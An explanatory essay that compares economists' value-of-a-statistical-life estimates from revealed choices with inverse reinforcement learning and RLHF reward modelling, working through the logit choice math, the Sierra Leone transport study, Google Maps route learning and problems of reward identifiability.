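# Inferring Values from Choices: What Economists Learned and What Reward Learning Can Use

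## Two fields that read values from choices

Revealed preference means inferring what people value from what they choose when they bear the consequences. A driver who pays extra for a car with more airbags could have spent that money on something else, so the purchase is some evidence of how much the driver cares about surviving a crash. Economists have used such choices for about half a century to estimate how people trade money against danger. A branch of machine learning has done something similar since 2000. Its researchers want AI systems to pursue things people care about but nobody has managed to write down as a formula, so they infer the formula from human behaviour or from people's judgements of what a system produces.

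The two fields developed separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both and find that they have converged on similar mathematics. Both fields model a person as choosing whatever offers the highest expected reward, given that person's beliefs about what will follow, and both allow for influences on the choice that an observer cannot see.

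### The value of a statistical life

The best-known number to come out of the economists' work is the value of a statistical life (VSL): the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan (2013), in *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings*, work the standard example. Two jobs are alike except that one carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a fatal injury, while the other is completely safe and pays $80 a year less. A worker who takes the safe job gives up $80 to be rid of the risk, and so

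VSL = money given up ÷ reduction in risk = $80 ÷ 0.00001 = $8,000,000.

If 100,000 workers each make this choice, together they give up the same $8 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody can know whose life is saved.

The VSL is a rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, though newcomers often mistake it for the price of a person. The worker who forgoes $80 has not offered to die for $8 million, and the figure gives no guidance on how much a rescue service should spend to save a particular trapped miner. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which uses the VSL to weigh pollution rules, tries to prevent this mistake. Its question-and-answer page, *Mortality Risk Valuation*, explains that the VSL is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.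 The EPA has also proposed a different name, "value of mortality risk reduction", and a smaller unit, dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. In that unit the worker values safety at $8, which is the same rate but sounds much less like the price of a person. EPA rules typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the arithmetic does not justify using the rate for much larger risks.

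Employers set wages, so inferring what workers value from a gap in pay requires an argument. Kniesner and colleagues start from a market where safe and dangerous jobs pay the same. Everyone then wants the safe jobs, so employers with dangerous work have to raise pay to fill their posts. Some workers decide the extra money is worth the risk, and some employers find it cheaper to install machine guards than to keep paying extra. Once nobody gains by switching, the worker on the margin is indifferent between the two jobs, so the gap in pay equals what that worker wants for bearing the risk. Economists call this gap a compensating wage differential, the extra pay a job offers for an unpleasant or dangerous feature, other things equal.

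Roofers and office clerks also differ in schooling, region, union membership and much else, so economists run a hedonic wage study, a regression of wages on job features that include the risk of death. Kniesner and colleagues describe a 2004 study by W. Kip Viscusi, who sorted American workplace deaths into 720 combinations of industry and occupation and matched the death rates to survey data on individual workers' pay. The average risk was 4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. Viscusi's baseline estimate of the value of a statistical life (VSL) was $12.1 million, or about $121 a year in extra pay for each additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Estimates in the literature run from $0 to $40 million. Kniesner and colleagues think that better models and better risk data narrow this to between $4 million and $10 million, which is below Viscusi's baseline.

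### From an essay to a government standard

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Thomas Schelling proposed valuing small changes in the risk of death by what they are worth to the people who face them. He observed that strangers will send money to save one sick child they have read about, but hardly anyone gives on hearing that worse hospitals will cause a barely noticeable rise in deaths. In *The Value of Saving a Life* (1976), Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen estimated this value by comparing wages across risky occupations with actuaries' death rates for those occupations.

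Regulators adopted the method within a decade. The EPA's first economic guidance, in 1983, gave a VSL range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. A year later, the agency used six wage studies, with a central estimate of $4.6 million, to assess its standard for airborne particles. Federal agencies must now do a formal benefit-cost analysis of any rule expected to have an economic impact of $100 million or more, and when such a rule saves lives, the VSL usually determines how large the estimated benefits are. Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, calls it "the most important single economic parameter" in the evaluation of government regulations, and adds that the values in use are based mainly on labour market estimates.

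The Department of Transportation has had department-wide values since a 1993 memorandum. Its value of a statistical life was $5.8 million in 2008, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance* (2011). The current value is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the web page for its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). That increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes, since the method has not changed since 2013. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives almost the same central value for the Department of Health and Human Services, $14.1 million in 2025 dollars, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

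The EPA recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) put the agency's recent working figure at about $11.7 million. In *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) trace the EPA's estimate to 17 hedonic wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991, though the EPA counts 26 studies on its own page. They argue that newer research is rich enough to replace the estimate.

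Agencies apply the same VSL to everyone, regardless of age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from this in 2024 with guidance that set a child's VSL at twice an adult's in sensitivity analyses, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that other agencies don't do this and that the evidence came from only four survey studies. The single value is a policy convention, and VSL estimates actually vary with income and age, as Kniesner and colleagues point out.

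### The EPA's decision of January 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, particles of 2.5 micrometres or less). The change came with a rule on new gas turbines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). In its economic analysis for the rule, the EPA (2026) argues that its earlier practice gave the public a false sense of precision. For example, a national average benefit per ton of pollution hides differences in weather, atmospheric chemistry and the number of people living nearby, and the health effects become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner. The agency will still report emissions, and it intends to return to money values once it has enough confidence in the modelling. The estimated net cost saving from the turbine rule is $34 million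 to $87 million over 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate, with no dollar figure for health effects.

Some accounts describe a broader change. The Fortune piece reports that the VSL is going to zero, and *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the agency will consider only the costs to industry when it sets pollution limits. The EPA's own text covers PM2.5 and ozone, and its page recommending a VSL of $7.4 million, updated on 26 January, was still up after the rule came out. But lower mortality from those two pollutants has supplied most of the benefits of all federal regulation for several decades, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from Resources for the Future, a research institute for environmental economics.

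An analyst who wants to put a dollar value on a ton of soot needs to know how many deaths it causes and what people would pay to avoid that much risk. The EPA's complaints are nearly all about the number of deaths. The agency mentions the valuation of mortality only once, in a list of uncertainties, so its decision is weak evidence on whether economists have misread workers' choices. Resources for the Future also argues in its rebuttal that the agency has published confidence intervals and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still gives dollar figures for compliance costs, which are uncertain too. The point about costs seems right, because omitting the dollar value of the benefits is no more accurate than giving a wide range, and a reader in a hurry will take the omission to mean zero.

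Economists outside the EPA still put a dollar value on health benefits. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the EPA's completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It valued the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal alone at more than twice the savings estimated by the EPA.

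### Reward functions and how machines learn them

In machine learning the counterpart of a person's values is a reward function: a function that scores states, actions or outputs, and that developers train an AI system to maximise. Chess has an obvious one, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Given that function, a program can play against itself over and over, learn which moves lead to higher scores, and end up stronger than any human player. This kind of training by trial and error is reinforcement learning. In the usual notation r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the system looks for a rule of behaviour that makes the expected value of

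r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Few tasks come with a scoring rule like that of chess. Rawat and Rust use the example of scrambling an egg, from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, where a reward for speed would produce raw egg. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In route planning, for example, a traveller who regularly drives four minutes longer to avoid a steep hill gives evidence about how they value avoiding hills, much as the worker in the $80 example gives evidence about how they value avoiding danger. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters, reflecting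 how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations from the fitted function improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL in a real-world setting.

A system could also just copy the trips. This is imitation learning, and its advantage is that it doesn't assume travellers choose well. But it is little help on roads where nobody has recorded a trip. A reward function can still score those roads if it has captured what travellers cared about.

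Preference learning fits a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. For example, a rater (a person who compares or scores AI outputs to produce training data) might see two drafts of a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler and mark the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons and fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives higher scores to the drafts raters tend to pick. The fit normally relies on the logit choice rule, which the next section explains. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater doesn't have to send the letter or live with the result, so the method is closer to an economist's survey than to a wage study.

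### What else goes into a choice

All of these methods infer values from choices, but choices have other causes, and the economist sees only which job the worker took. The $8 million follows only if the worker knew that the risk was 1 in 100,000. A worker who believed it was 2 in 100,000 thought the $80 was buying twice as much safety, which implies a VSL of $4 million. If the safe job was the only one within reach of home, the worker made no trade-off, but the wage data would still appear to show one. Two people who fear death equally may also take different jobs, because losing $80 hurts more when the rent is overdue. The worker may also have misread the pay scale.

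Raters' verdicts contain the same mixture. A rater who prefers the letter that cites a tenancy law may not know that the law does not exist. She may dislike both drafts but have no way to ask for a third. If the company pays her by the comparison, she has a reason to hurry, and she will sometimes click the wrong button. Developers who fit a reward model to her verdicts without allowing for any of this will wrongly infer that she prefers letters that cite invented laws.

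The fields differ more in how they use the values they infer. A regulator needs an exchange rate between money and deaths prevented. The Department of Transportation multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths a rule should prevent and compares the result with the rule's cost. If the VSL is 20% too high, the benefit from lives saved is also 20% too high, but the error changes the decision only for rules whose benefits and costs were already close. People also see the figure before acting on it, and they can decline to use it, as the EPA did in January.

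Economists do sometimes apply their estimates to conditions far from those in their data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax. They then used those estimates to forecast what would happen under quite different rates, giving people a forecast they could debate.

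Reward learners use the inferred function as a target. They give it to a system that searches for whatever scores highest, and the search can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose that a route planner's reward function is accurate for ordinary roads but rates a few farm tracks far too highly because it had little data on them. The function fits past trips well, since hardly anyone drove on the tracks, but the planner now sends people down them. A chatbot can likewise produce kinds of answer that no rater compared, and training pushes it towards the ones that the reward model overrates. For Rawat and Rust, much of the reason to do IRL is to get sensible behaviour in situations outside the demonstrations, so the function has to be right where nobody has yet checked it.

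## The choice model both fields use

To infer values from choices, an analyst first needs a rule that gives the probability of a person picking each option, based on what the options are worth to them. The simplest rule, that people always pick the option worth most to them, does not fit real data. Among a hundred workers who look identical on paper and face the two jobs in the $80 example, some will take the safe job and others the dangerous one. Under the simplest rule, identical workers would all choose the same job, whatever value they put on safety.

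Economists get round this with a random utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility but part of that utility is invisible to the observer. They write the utility of option j as

Uⱼ = Vⱼ + εⱼ.

Here Vⱼ depends on things the analyst has recorded, such as pay and risk. Everything else goes into εⱼ, such as whether the worker's brother has a job at the dangerous plant or the bus stops outside the safe one. The worker knows both parts and takes the better job, but the analyst knows only Vⱼ, so they treat εⱼ as a random draw and can give only the probability of each choice.

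### From hidden utility to the logit rule

That probability depends on how the hidden part varies. Researchers usually assume that each ε is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve on which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the resulting choice probability in a few lines.

Option k wins if its utility equals some number x and every other option's utility is below x. The density for the first event is exp(Vₖ − x) · exp(−exp(Vₖ − x)), and the chance that option j falls below x is exp(−exp(Vⱼ − x)). Multiplying these together merges the double exponentials:

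exp(Vₖ) · exp(−x) · exp(−S · exp(−x)), where S = exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ).

It remains to add this up over every possible x. Substituting u = exp(−x) turns the sum into exp(Vₖ) times the integral of exp(−Su) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. So

P(k) = exp(Vₖ) ÷ [exp(V₁) + … + exp(Vₙ)].

This is the logit choice rule, called softmax in machine learning. The odds of choosing k over j are exp(Vₖ − Vⱼ), so they rise exponentially with the difference in utility. With two options, the chance of choosing the first is 50% if both have the same V, 73% if its V is higher by 1, and 88% if its V is higher by 2. When the hidden part varies more or less than the rule assumes, analysts divide every V by a scale σ. If σ is small, people nearly always choose the option with the higher V, and if it is very large, they choose each option about equally often.

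Researchers choose the Gumbel curve mainly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive, but other natural candidates, such as the normal distribution, give no simple formula when there are many options. The normal version is manageable with two options, a case that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) calls the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

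The logit rule also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available, which can make its predictions badly wrong. Suppose half a town's commuters drive and half take the bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses a new colour. If an analyst enters the new colour as a third option, the rule predicts that only a third of commuters will drive, although no driver has a reason to switch.

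### Pairwise comparisons as two-option choices

With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(V₁) gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂))).

Replacing V with a reward r gives the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which developers use to train a reward model on raters' comparisons. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that it is the same model as economists' binary logit.

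If the reward model scores the first letter to the landlord about the broken boiler at 2.0 and the second at 0.9, the difference of 1.1 implies a 75% probability that a rater will prefer the first. Developers train the model by maximum likelihood, adjusting the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual verdict. Here the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picked the first letter and 1.39 if she picked the second, so a less probable verdict shifts the scores further. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes fitting a random utility model in this way as the standard practice in RLHF.

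The options in RLHF are whole answers, often hundreds of words long, and a neural network computes r from the text. In a wage or travel study, V is usually a weighted sum of a few recorded attributes. Both use the same choice rule, which depends only on differences between the options' values, so adding ten points to the scores of both letters would not change the probability of choosing either one.

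### Trade-off rates are ratios

Suppose that an option's recorded utility is

V = −a × (risk of death) − b × (cost in dollars).

If the risk rises by Δp, utility falls by a × Δp. To make up for this, the person's costs have to fall by an amount Δm such that b × Δm = a × Δp. The rate at which the person trades money against risk is therefore

VSL = Δm ÷ Δp = a ÷ b,

the weight on risk divided by the weight on money.

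The ratio of the two weights is more informative than either weight alone, because both weights depend on how much the hidden part of utility varies. Suppose a logit fit gives a weight of 0.8 for each 1 in 100,000 of risk and 0.01 for each dollar. The ratio is $80 per 1 in 100,000, or $8 million per statistical life. In a second group with the same values but twice as much hidden variation, the fitted weights would be 0.4 and 0.005, and the ratio would still be $8 million.

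A route planner's reward function can give such rates too. If it is a weighted sum, dividing the weight on hills by the weight on minutes gives the number of extra minutes travellers will accept to avoid a hill. A chatbot's reward model usually has no price among its inputs, so developers can't divide by a weight on money.

### Crossing the estuary in Sierra Leone

León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated this ratio from journeys between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and the country's international airport. An estuary up to 16 km wide, with no bridge, separates the two. Driving around it takes more than six hours on poor roads, so air travellers had to choose between up to four kinds of craft. They calculated the death rate for each craft using accidents between 2005 and 2012 and estimates of passenger numbers.

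| Option | Fare | Minutes | Deaths per 100,000 trips | Share of trips in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 | 100, including a bus | 4.43 | 57% |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 | 2.55 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | $35–60 | 40 | 3.88 | 16% |
| Helicopter | $70–80 | 12 | 18.41 | 2% |

The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry and lowers the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. For a traveller who is indifferent between them and puts no value on time,

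VSL = $38 ÷ 0.0000188 ≈ $2.0 million.

But the water taxi also saves 55 minutes. If the traveller values time at $20 an hour, the saving is worth about $18.30, so only about $19.70 of the fare difference pays for safety, and the VSL falls to about $1.05 million. This assumes the water taxi takes 45 minutes, as León and Miguel say in their text. Their summary of the options says 35 minutes, which would lower the VSL to about $870,000.

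Few travellers are exactly indifferent, so a single choice gives only a bound. If fare, time and risk are all that matter, a traveller who values time at $20 an hour and takes the water taxi has a VSL of at least $1.05 million, and one who takes the ferry has a VSL of at most that. A traveller who values time above about $41 an hour would take the water taxi even without caring about the risk, because the time saved is worth more than the extra fare, so that choice gives no information about their VSL. The non-African travellers in the study earned $47.60 an hour on average, so for many of them the evidence has to come from choices that involve the hovercraft or the helicopter.

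A logit model pools many such choices. León and Miguel's team interviewed 561 travellers at the landings in August and September 2012, taking one passenger in four, and nobody refused. They also asked about earlier trips, which brought the total to 1,793 trips. Because the hovercraft had run on and off over the years and the helicopter had stopped by the time of the survey, the same person had often chosen from different sets of options. In some cases this revealed their second choice as well as their first.

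León and Miguel calculated the cost of each option as the fare plus the travel time multiplied by the traveller's hourly wage. Among African travellers, the fitted weight was 10.2 for each extra 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the trip and −0.020 for each dollar of cost. Dividing the first by the second, ignoring the sign, gives about $510 for each 1 in 1,000 chance, or a VSL of about $510,000. León and Miguel report a higher average VSL, $577,000, presumably because they let the weights vary between travellers, and averaging each traveller's ratio gives a different result from dividing the average weights. The average for non-Africans is $924,000. Both averages are in dollars adjusted for purchasing power. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from $398,000 to $1.14 million for Africans and from $685,000 to $1.26 million for non-Africans.

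The estimates are sensitive to how León and Miguel set up the model. A plain logit, which uses the same weights for everyone, gives $778,000 for Africans and $2.96 million for non-Africans, with an interval for non-Africans from −$4.7 million to $10.6 million. That interval is too wide to be reassuring, though León and Miguel call the plain logit results reassuringly similar to their main ones. Their main results use a mixed logit, which lets weights vary between people according to a distribution that the analyst chooses. They chose a triangular distribution that rules out any traveller liking danger or high fares. Normal and log-normal distributions gave much less precise results, so some of the precision comes from choosing the triangular distribution. The African estimate also nearly doubled, from $295,000, when they added travellers' ratings of features such as comfort, noise and crowding.

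The risk figures are less precise than they look, because the water taxi's death rate is based on a single accident that killed five people. A second such accident over the same number of trips would have doubled the rate to 5.10, above the ferry's, and the extra $38 would have bought no added safety.

León and Miguel apply their African estimate to a proposed $312 million airport that travellers could reach by road. If the road were only as safe as the water taxi, the new airport would save about 9.45 lives, worth $5.5 million, each year. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of those savings is about $60 million, or a fifth of the construction cost.

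### Choices that lead to further choices

Many choices also affect what a person can choose next. Suppose the manager of a bus garage decides each month whether to replace an engine. Waiting saves money now but leaves the garage with an older engine next month. Economists call such decisions dynamic discrete choices, and John Rust extended the logit model to them in 1987.

The value of taking action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to:

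Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it. If there were no hidden influences, V(s) would just be the largest Q available in state s. This is the ordinary Bellman equation. With hidden influences, the manager picks the action with the highest Q + ε. If each ε is a Gumbel draw that averages zero, the expected value of the best action, before the draws are known, is

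V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) ÷ σ),

where the sum now runs over the available actions. The two lines together make up the soft Bellman equation. The chance that the manager takes action a is the logit rule again, with Q in place of V.

For example, let σ be 1 and let both actions have a Q of 10. Then V is log(e¹⁰ + e¹⁰), or about 10.69. The extra 0.69 is what the manager expects to gain from being free to choose. If the best mechanic is off sick this month, which the analyst's data doesn't show, the manager can wait. As σ shrinks, this gain disappears and V approaches the largest Q.

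To estimate the reward function, the analyst chooses a set of weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, and computes the probability of the manager's recorded decisions. The analyst then adjusts the weights to maximize that probability. Each new set of weights requires solving the whole planning problem again, so these models take a lot of computation when there are many states.

### Why the two fields get the same formulas

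Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equations in 2010 without assuming any hidden shocks. In their method, maximum causal entropy IRL, the analyst averages features of behaviour, such as a driver's minutes on the road and number of hills climbed, over the demonstrations. Many different rules of behaviour would reproduce these averages, and the method selects the most random of them, because a less random rule would include patterns that the data do not require. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is −Σ q log q for choice probabilities q. It is zero for a choice made with certainty and 0.69 for a coin toss. The word "causal" refers to a correction of a 2008 version, which, as Rawat and Rust explain, also counted randomness in the environment and was therefore biased towards risky behaviour.

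Kang's lecture note shows why entropy leads back to the logit rule. Suppose a person picks the probabilities qₐ of each action to maximise average value plus entropy:

Σ qₐQₐ − Σ qₐ log qₐ.

At the maximum, Qₐ − log qₐ − 1 is the same for every action, so qₐ is proportional to exp(Qₐ), which is the logit rule. The maximum is log Σ exp(Qₐ), as in the soft Bellman equation. For the garage manager with two actions each worth 10, the best plan is to toss a coin. The average value is 10 and the entropy is 0.69, so the total is again 10.69.

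The two fields' fitted weights also agree in the case Rawat and Rust consider, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. In an econometrician's maximum likelihood fit, the slope of the log-likelihood equals the gap between the recorded feature averages and the averages the model predicts. The fit is best where this gap is zero, which is the condition Ziebart and colleagues imposed at the start. The equivalence requires the econometrician's assumptions that the shocks are Gumbel, add to the reward, and are independent from one period to the next. A mechanic's long illness would violate independence because it affects the manager's decisions for months.

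A similar calculation appears when developers tune a chatbot against a reward model. They usually penalise the chatbot for drifting from the original model. According to Rawat, the optimal probability of answer y is then proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ λ), where π₀ is the original model's probability and λ is the strength of the penalty. This is the logit rule with the original model's probabilities as starting weights. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, solves the formula for r and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown normalising constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Developers can then train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

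### Hidden reasons, deliberate randomness or mistakes

Kang concludes that the two models are "statistically indistinguishable" in records of what people did. But the models differ in why a choice looks random. In dynamic discrete choice, the manager has a definite best action every month and takes it, and the choice looks random only to an observer who lacks some of the facts. In the entropy model, the manager prefers to randomise. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's more natural interpretation, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, though that model covers only a single decision.

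Some IRL researchers treat the randomness as error. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, uses the logit rule but calculates Q from the ordinary Bellman equation. It assumes that the person plans as though all later choices will be perfect, then makes mistakes when acting. This calculation leaves out the 0.69 bonus for future freedom of choice, so in sequential problems its predictions can differ slightly from the other two.

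The interpretation matters when somebody acts on the estimates. Suppose that V is 10 for option A and 9 for option B, with σ equal to 1, so that 27% of people choose B. If hidden reasons explain the choices, letting people choose gives them an average value of log(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or 10.31. If the people who chose B slipped, the average is only 9.73. Giving everyone A would yield 10, which is a loss of 0.31 in the first case and a gain of 0.27 in the second, though the choice data are the same in both. RLHF developers can fit a reward model without settling the question, but a chatbot that always writes the top-scoring letter may be correcting raters' slips or overriding good reasons that some of them had.

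### Route choices on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applies this model on a very large scale. It is a revealed preference study in the economists' sense, because travellers who take a longer route spend the extra minutes themselves. The road network has 200 million states, each roughly a stretch of road. The researchers fitted rewards to 110 million trips and held back 10 million for checking, all from a two-week period.

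They counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of trips. Google's existing formula, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%, and the IRL model matched 49.6%. The reported 16% improvement for drivers is a gain of about seven percentage points, and about half of driving trips still differ from the prediction somewhere. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, in a test covering nine cities and their surroundings, the match rate rose from about 45% to 56%.

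Solving the soft Bellman equation over long routes is slow, so Barnes and colleagues used it only for the first ten steps and assumed travellers took the single best path after that. This ten-step method trained 70% faster than the full version and matched slightly more routes. They suggest that travellers may also weigh nearby alternatives and only approximate the rest of the journey. But the choice model made little difference to the predictions. In the nine-city driving test, with the most flexible reward function, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of trips, maximum entropy IRL 50.1% and the ten-step method 50.3%.

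The form of the reward function mattered more. With a weighted sum of road features, the ten-step method matched 45.5% of trips in the nine cities. When Barnes and colleagues allowed a separate adjustment for every stretch of road, it matched 49.3%. Those adjustments make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters, and they can account for anything that makes drivers use a road more or less than its recorded features would suggest. Some of that may be Google's own influence, since the trips come from people who were already getting directions from its app.

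Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some noisy or poorly chosen routes remain in their data despite heavy filtering, so the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. They also show that the adjustments for single stretches of road can compensate for errors in the map. Google's data wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers preferred that road to a long, narrow detour, so the model learned a large bonus for the gated stretch. The bonus helps predict routes, but its size depends on the map error as well as on what drivers like.

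## What choice data cannot settle on their own

Fitting the logit rule to someone's choices gives an estimate of what they value, but a very different reward function may fit the same choices equally well. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind, with the stated assumptions, would determine a single answer. A small version of the bus garage shows how identification can fail.

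Suppose an engine is either new or old. If the manager waits, the engine will be old next month. If the manager replaces it, next month's engine will be new. The manager follows the logit rule with σ = 1 and β = 0.9, and the analyst knows all of this except the rewards. Here are two candidates:

| Situation and action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| New engine, wait | 0 | 0 |
| New engine, replace | −6.7 | −4 |
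| Old engine, wait | −3 | 0 |
| Old engine, replace | −6.7 | −1 |

Under reward A, the manager loses 3 points for each month an old engine runs and 6.7 points for any replacement. Under reward B, running an old engine loses no more points than running a new one, but the manager hates scrapping an engine with life left in it. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives the same behaviour under both rewards. The manager replaces a new engine in 1.4% of months and an old one in 23%, so no amount of data from this garage could show which reward is right.

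Now suppose a supplier starts selling engines that never wear out, while the garage still has some old ones. Under reward A, the manager replaces an old engine in 90% of months, because a durable engine permanently ends the 3-point running cost. Under reward B, there is no running cost, and the manager replaces an old engine in 12% of months.

### Choices show only differences in long-run value

Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives

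log P(a | s) − log P(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

For an old engine, log(0.228 ÷ 0.772) is −1.22, so replacing it is worth 1.22 points less than waiting. But Q combines this month's reward with the value of everything that follows, and the manager's choices don't show how much of Q comes from each.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns that choice data leave unresolved. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the data supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown per state, or two in total in the garage example.

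The missing numbers form a function h that gives each state a value. Any choice of h turns a reward r into another that fits equally well:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E averages over the states that may follow. This is called reward shaping. Reward B is reward A shaped with h(new) = −27 and h(old) = −30. For waiting with an old engine, for instance, −3 + 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 0.

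Behaviour stays the same because the added terms cancel over time. Along any sequence of states they come to

[βh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β[βh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … = −h(s₀),

so every plan that starts from the same state gains or loses the same amount. The converse also holds. As Kang explains, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities only if some h links them, given the same β and the same transitions between states.

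The cancellation depends on those transitions. Reward B's value of zero for waiting with a new engine includes 0.9 × h(old), because a new engine used to be old a month later. A durable engine is still new a month later, so the terms no longer cancel and the two rewards give different predictions. A shaping term written as a function of the actual next state would adjust to the new transitions, but an estimate that lists one reward per state and action has the old garage's transitions built into it.

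The logarithm of the choice probability is a reward that always fits the data perfectly. If r(s, a) = log P(a | s), then the exponentials of the rewards in each state add up to one, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. Future values then have no effect on choices, and the logit rule returns the probabilities the analyst started with. This is true whatever the transitions are, so using this reward amounts to imitation. It predicts that the manager will go on replacing 23% of old engines even when the new ones last forever. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 warning to economists that people's decision rules change when policy does, so forecasting requires the actual rewards behind the rules.

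One-off choices are easier to interpret because, without a future, h only adds the same constant to every option in a situation and doesn't change the ratios of weights. The estuary crossings in Sierra Leone are nearly one-off choices. Job choices are less so, because today's job affects tomorrow's. Suppose a worker accepts a dangerous job for little extra pay because it leads to a foreman's post. A regression on current wages will make the worker look like someone who hardly minds danger.

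### What economists assume to get an answer

Economists usually start by assuming that they know β and that people's beliefs match the true odds. The second assumption, called rational expectations, lets economists estimate the transitions from records of what happened. The next section covers what happens when beliefs are wrong. Even when both assumptions hold, h is still unknown.

The standard way to fix h is an anchor action, an action whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's argument in steps. The logit rule implies that the value of a state equals the long-run value of the anchor action minus the log of its probability:

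V(s) = r(s, anchor) + β E[V(s′)] − log P(anchor | s).

V is the only unknown in the equation, which has one solution. Suppose the analyst in the garage example knows that any replacement has a reward of −6.7. For a new engine, V = −6.7 + 0.9V + 4.23, so V is about −24.7. The same equation for an old engine then gives about −27.4. Once V is known, the choice probabilities give Q for every action, and subtracting the discounted future value from Q gives the reward. The reward for waiting with an old engine is −3, as in reward A.

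An analyst who instead assumed that waiting always costs nothing would have inferred reward B. The two anchors fit the data equally well, but one gives a forecast of 90% and the other 12%.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", and it can accommodate any behaviour in the observed environment. For forecasts, though, Rawat and Rust are right to call the assumption "far from innocuous". Setting an action's reward to zero in a single state only fixes where the scale starts, but setting it to zero in every state assumes that the action's payoff never varies between states, which may be false.

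Some anchors are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid episodes. Quitting the story gives zero reward from then on, which let the researchers separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the average reward in each state can replace an anchor if a separate dataset records rewards for actions chosen by a known rule.

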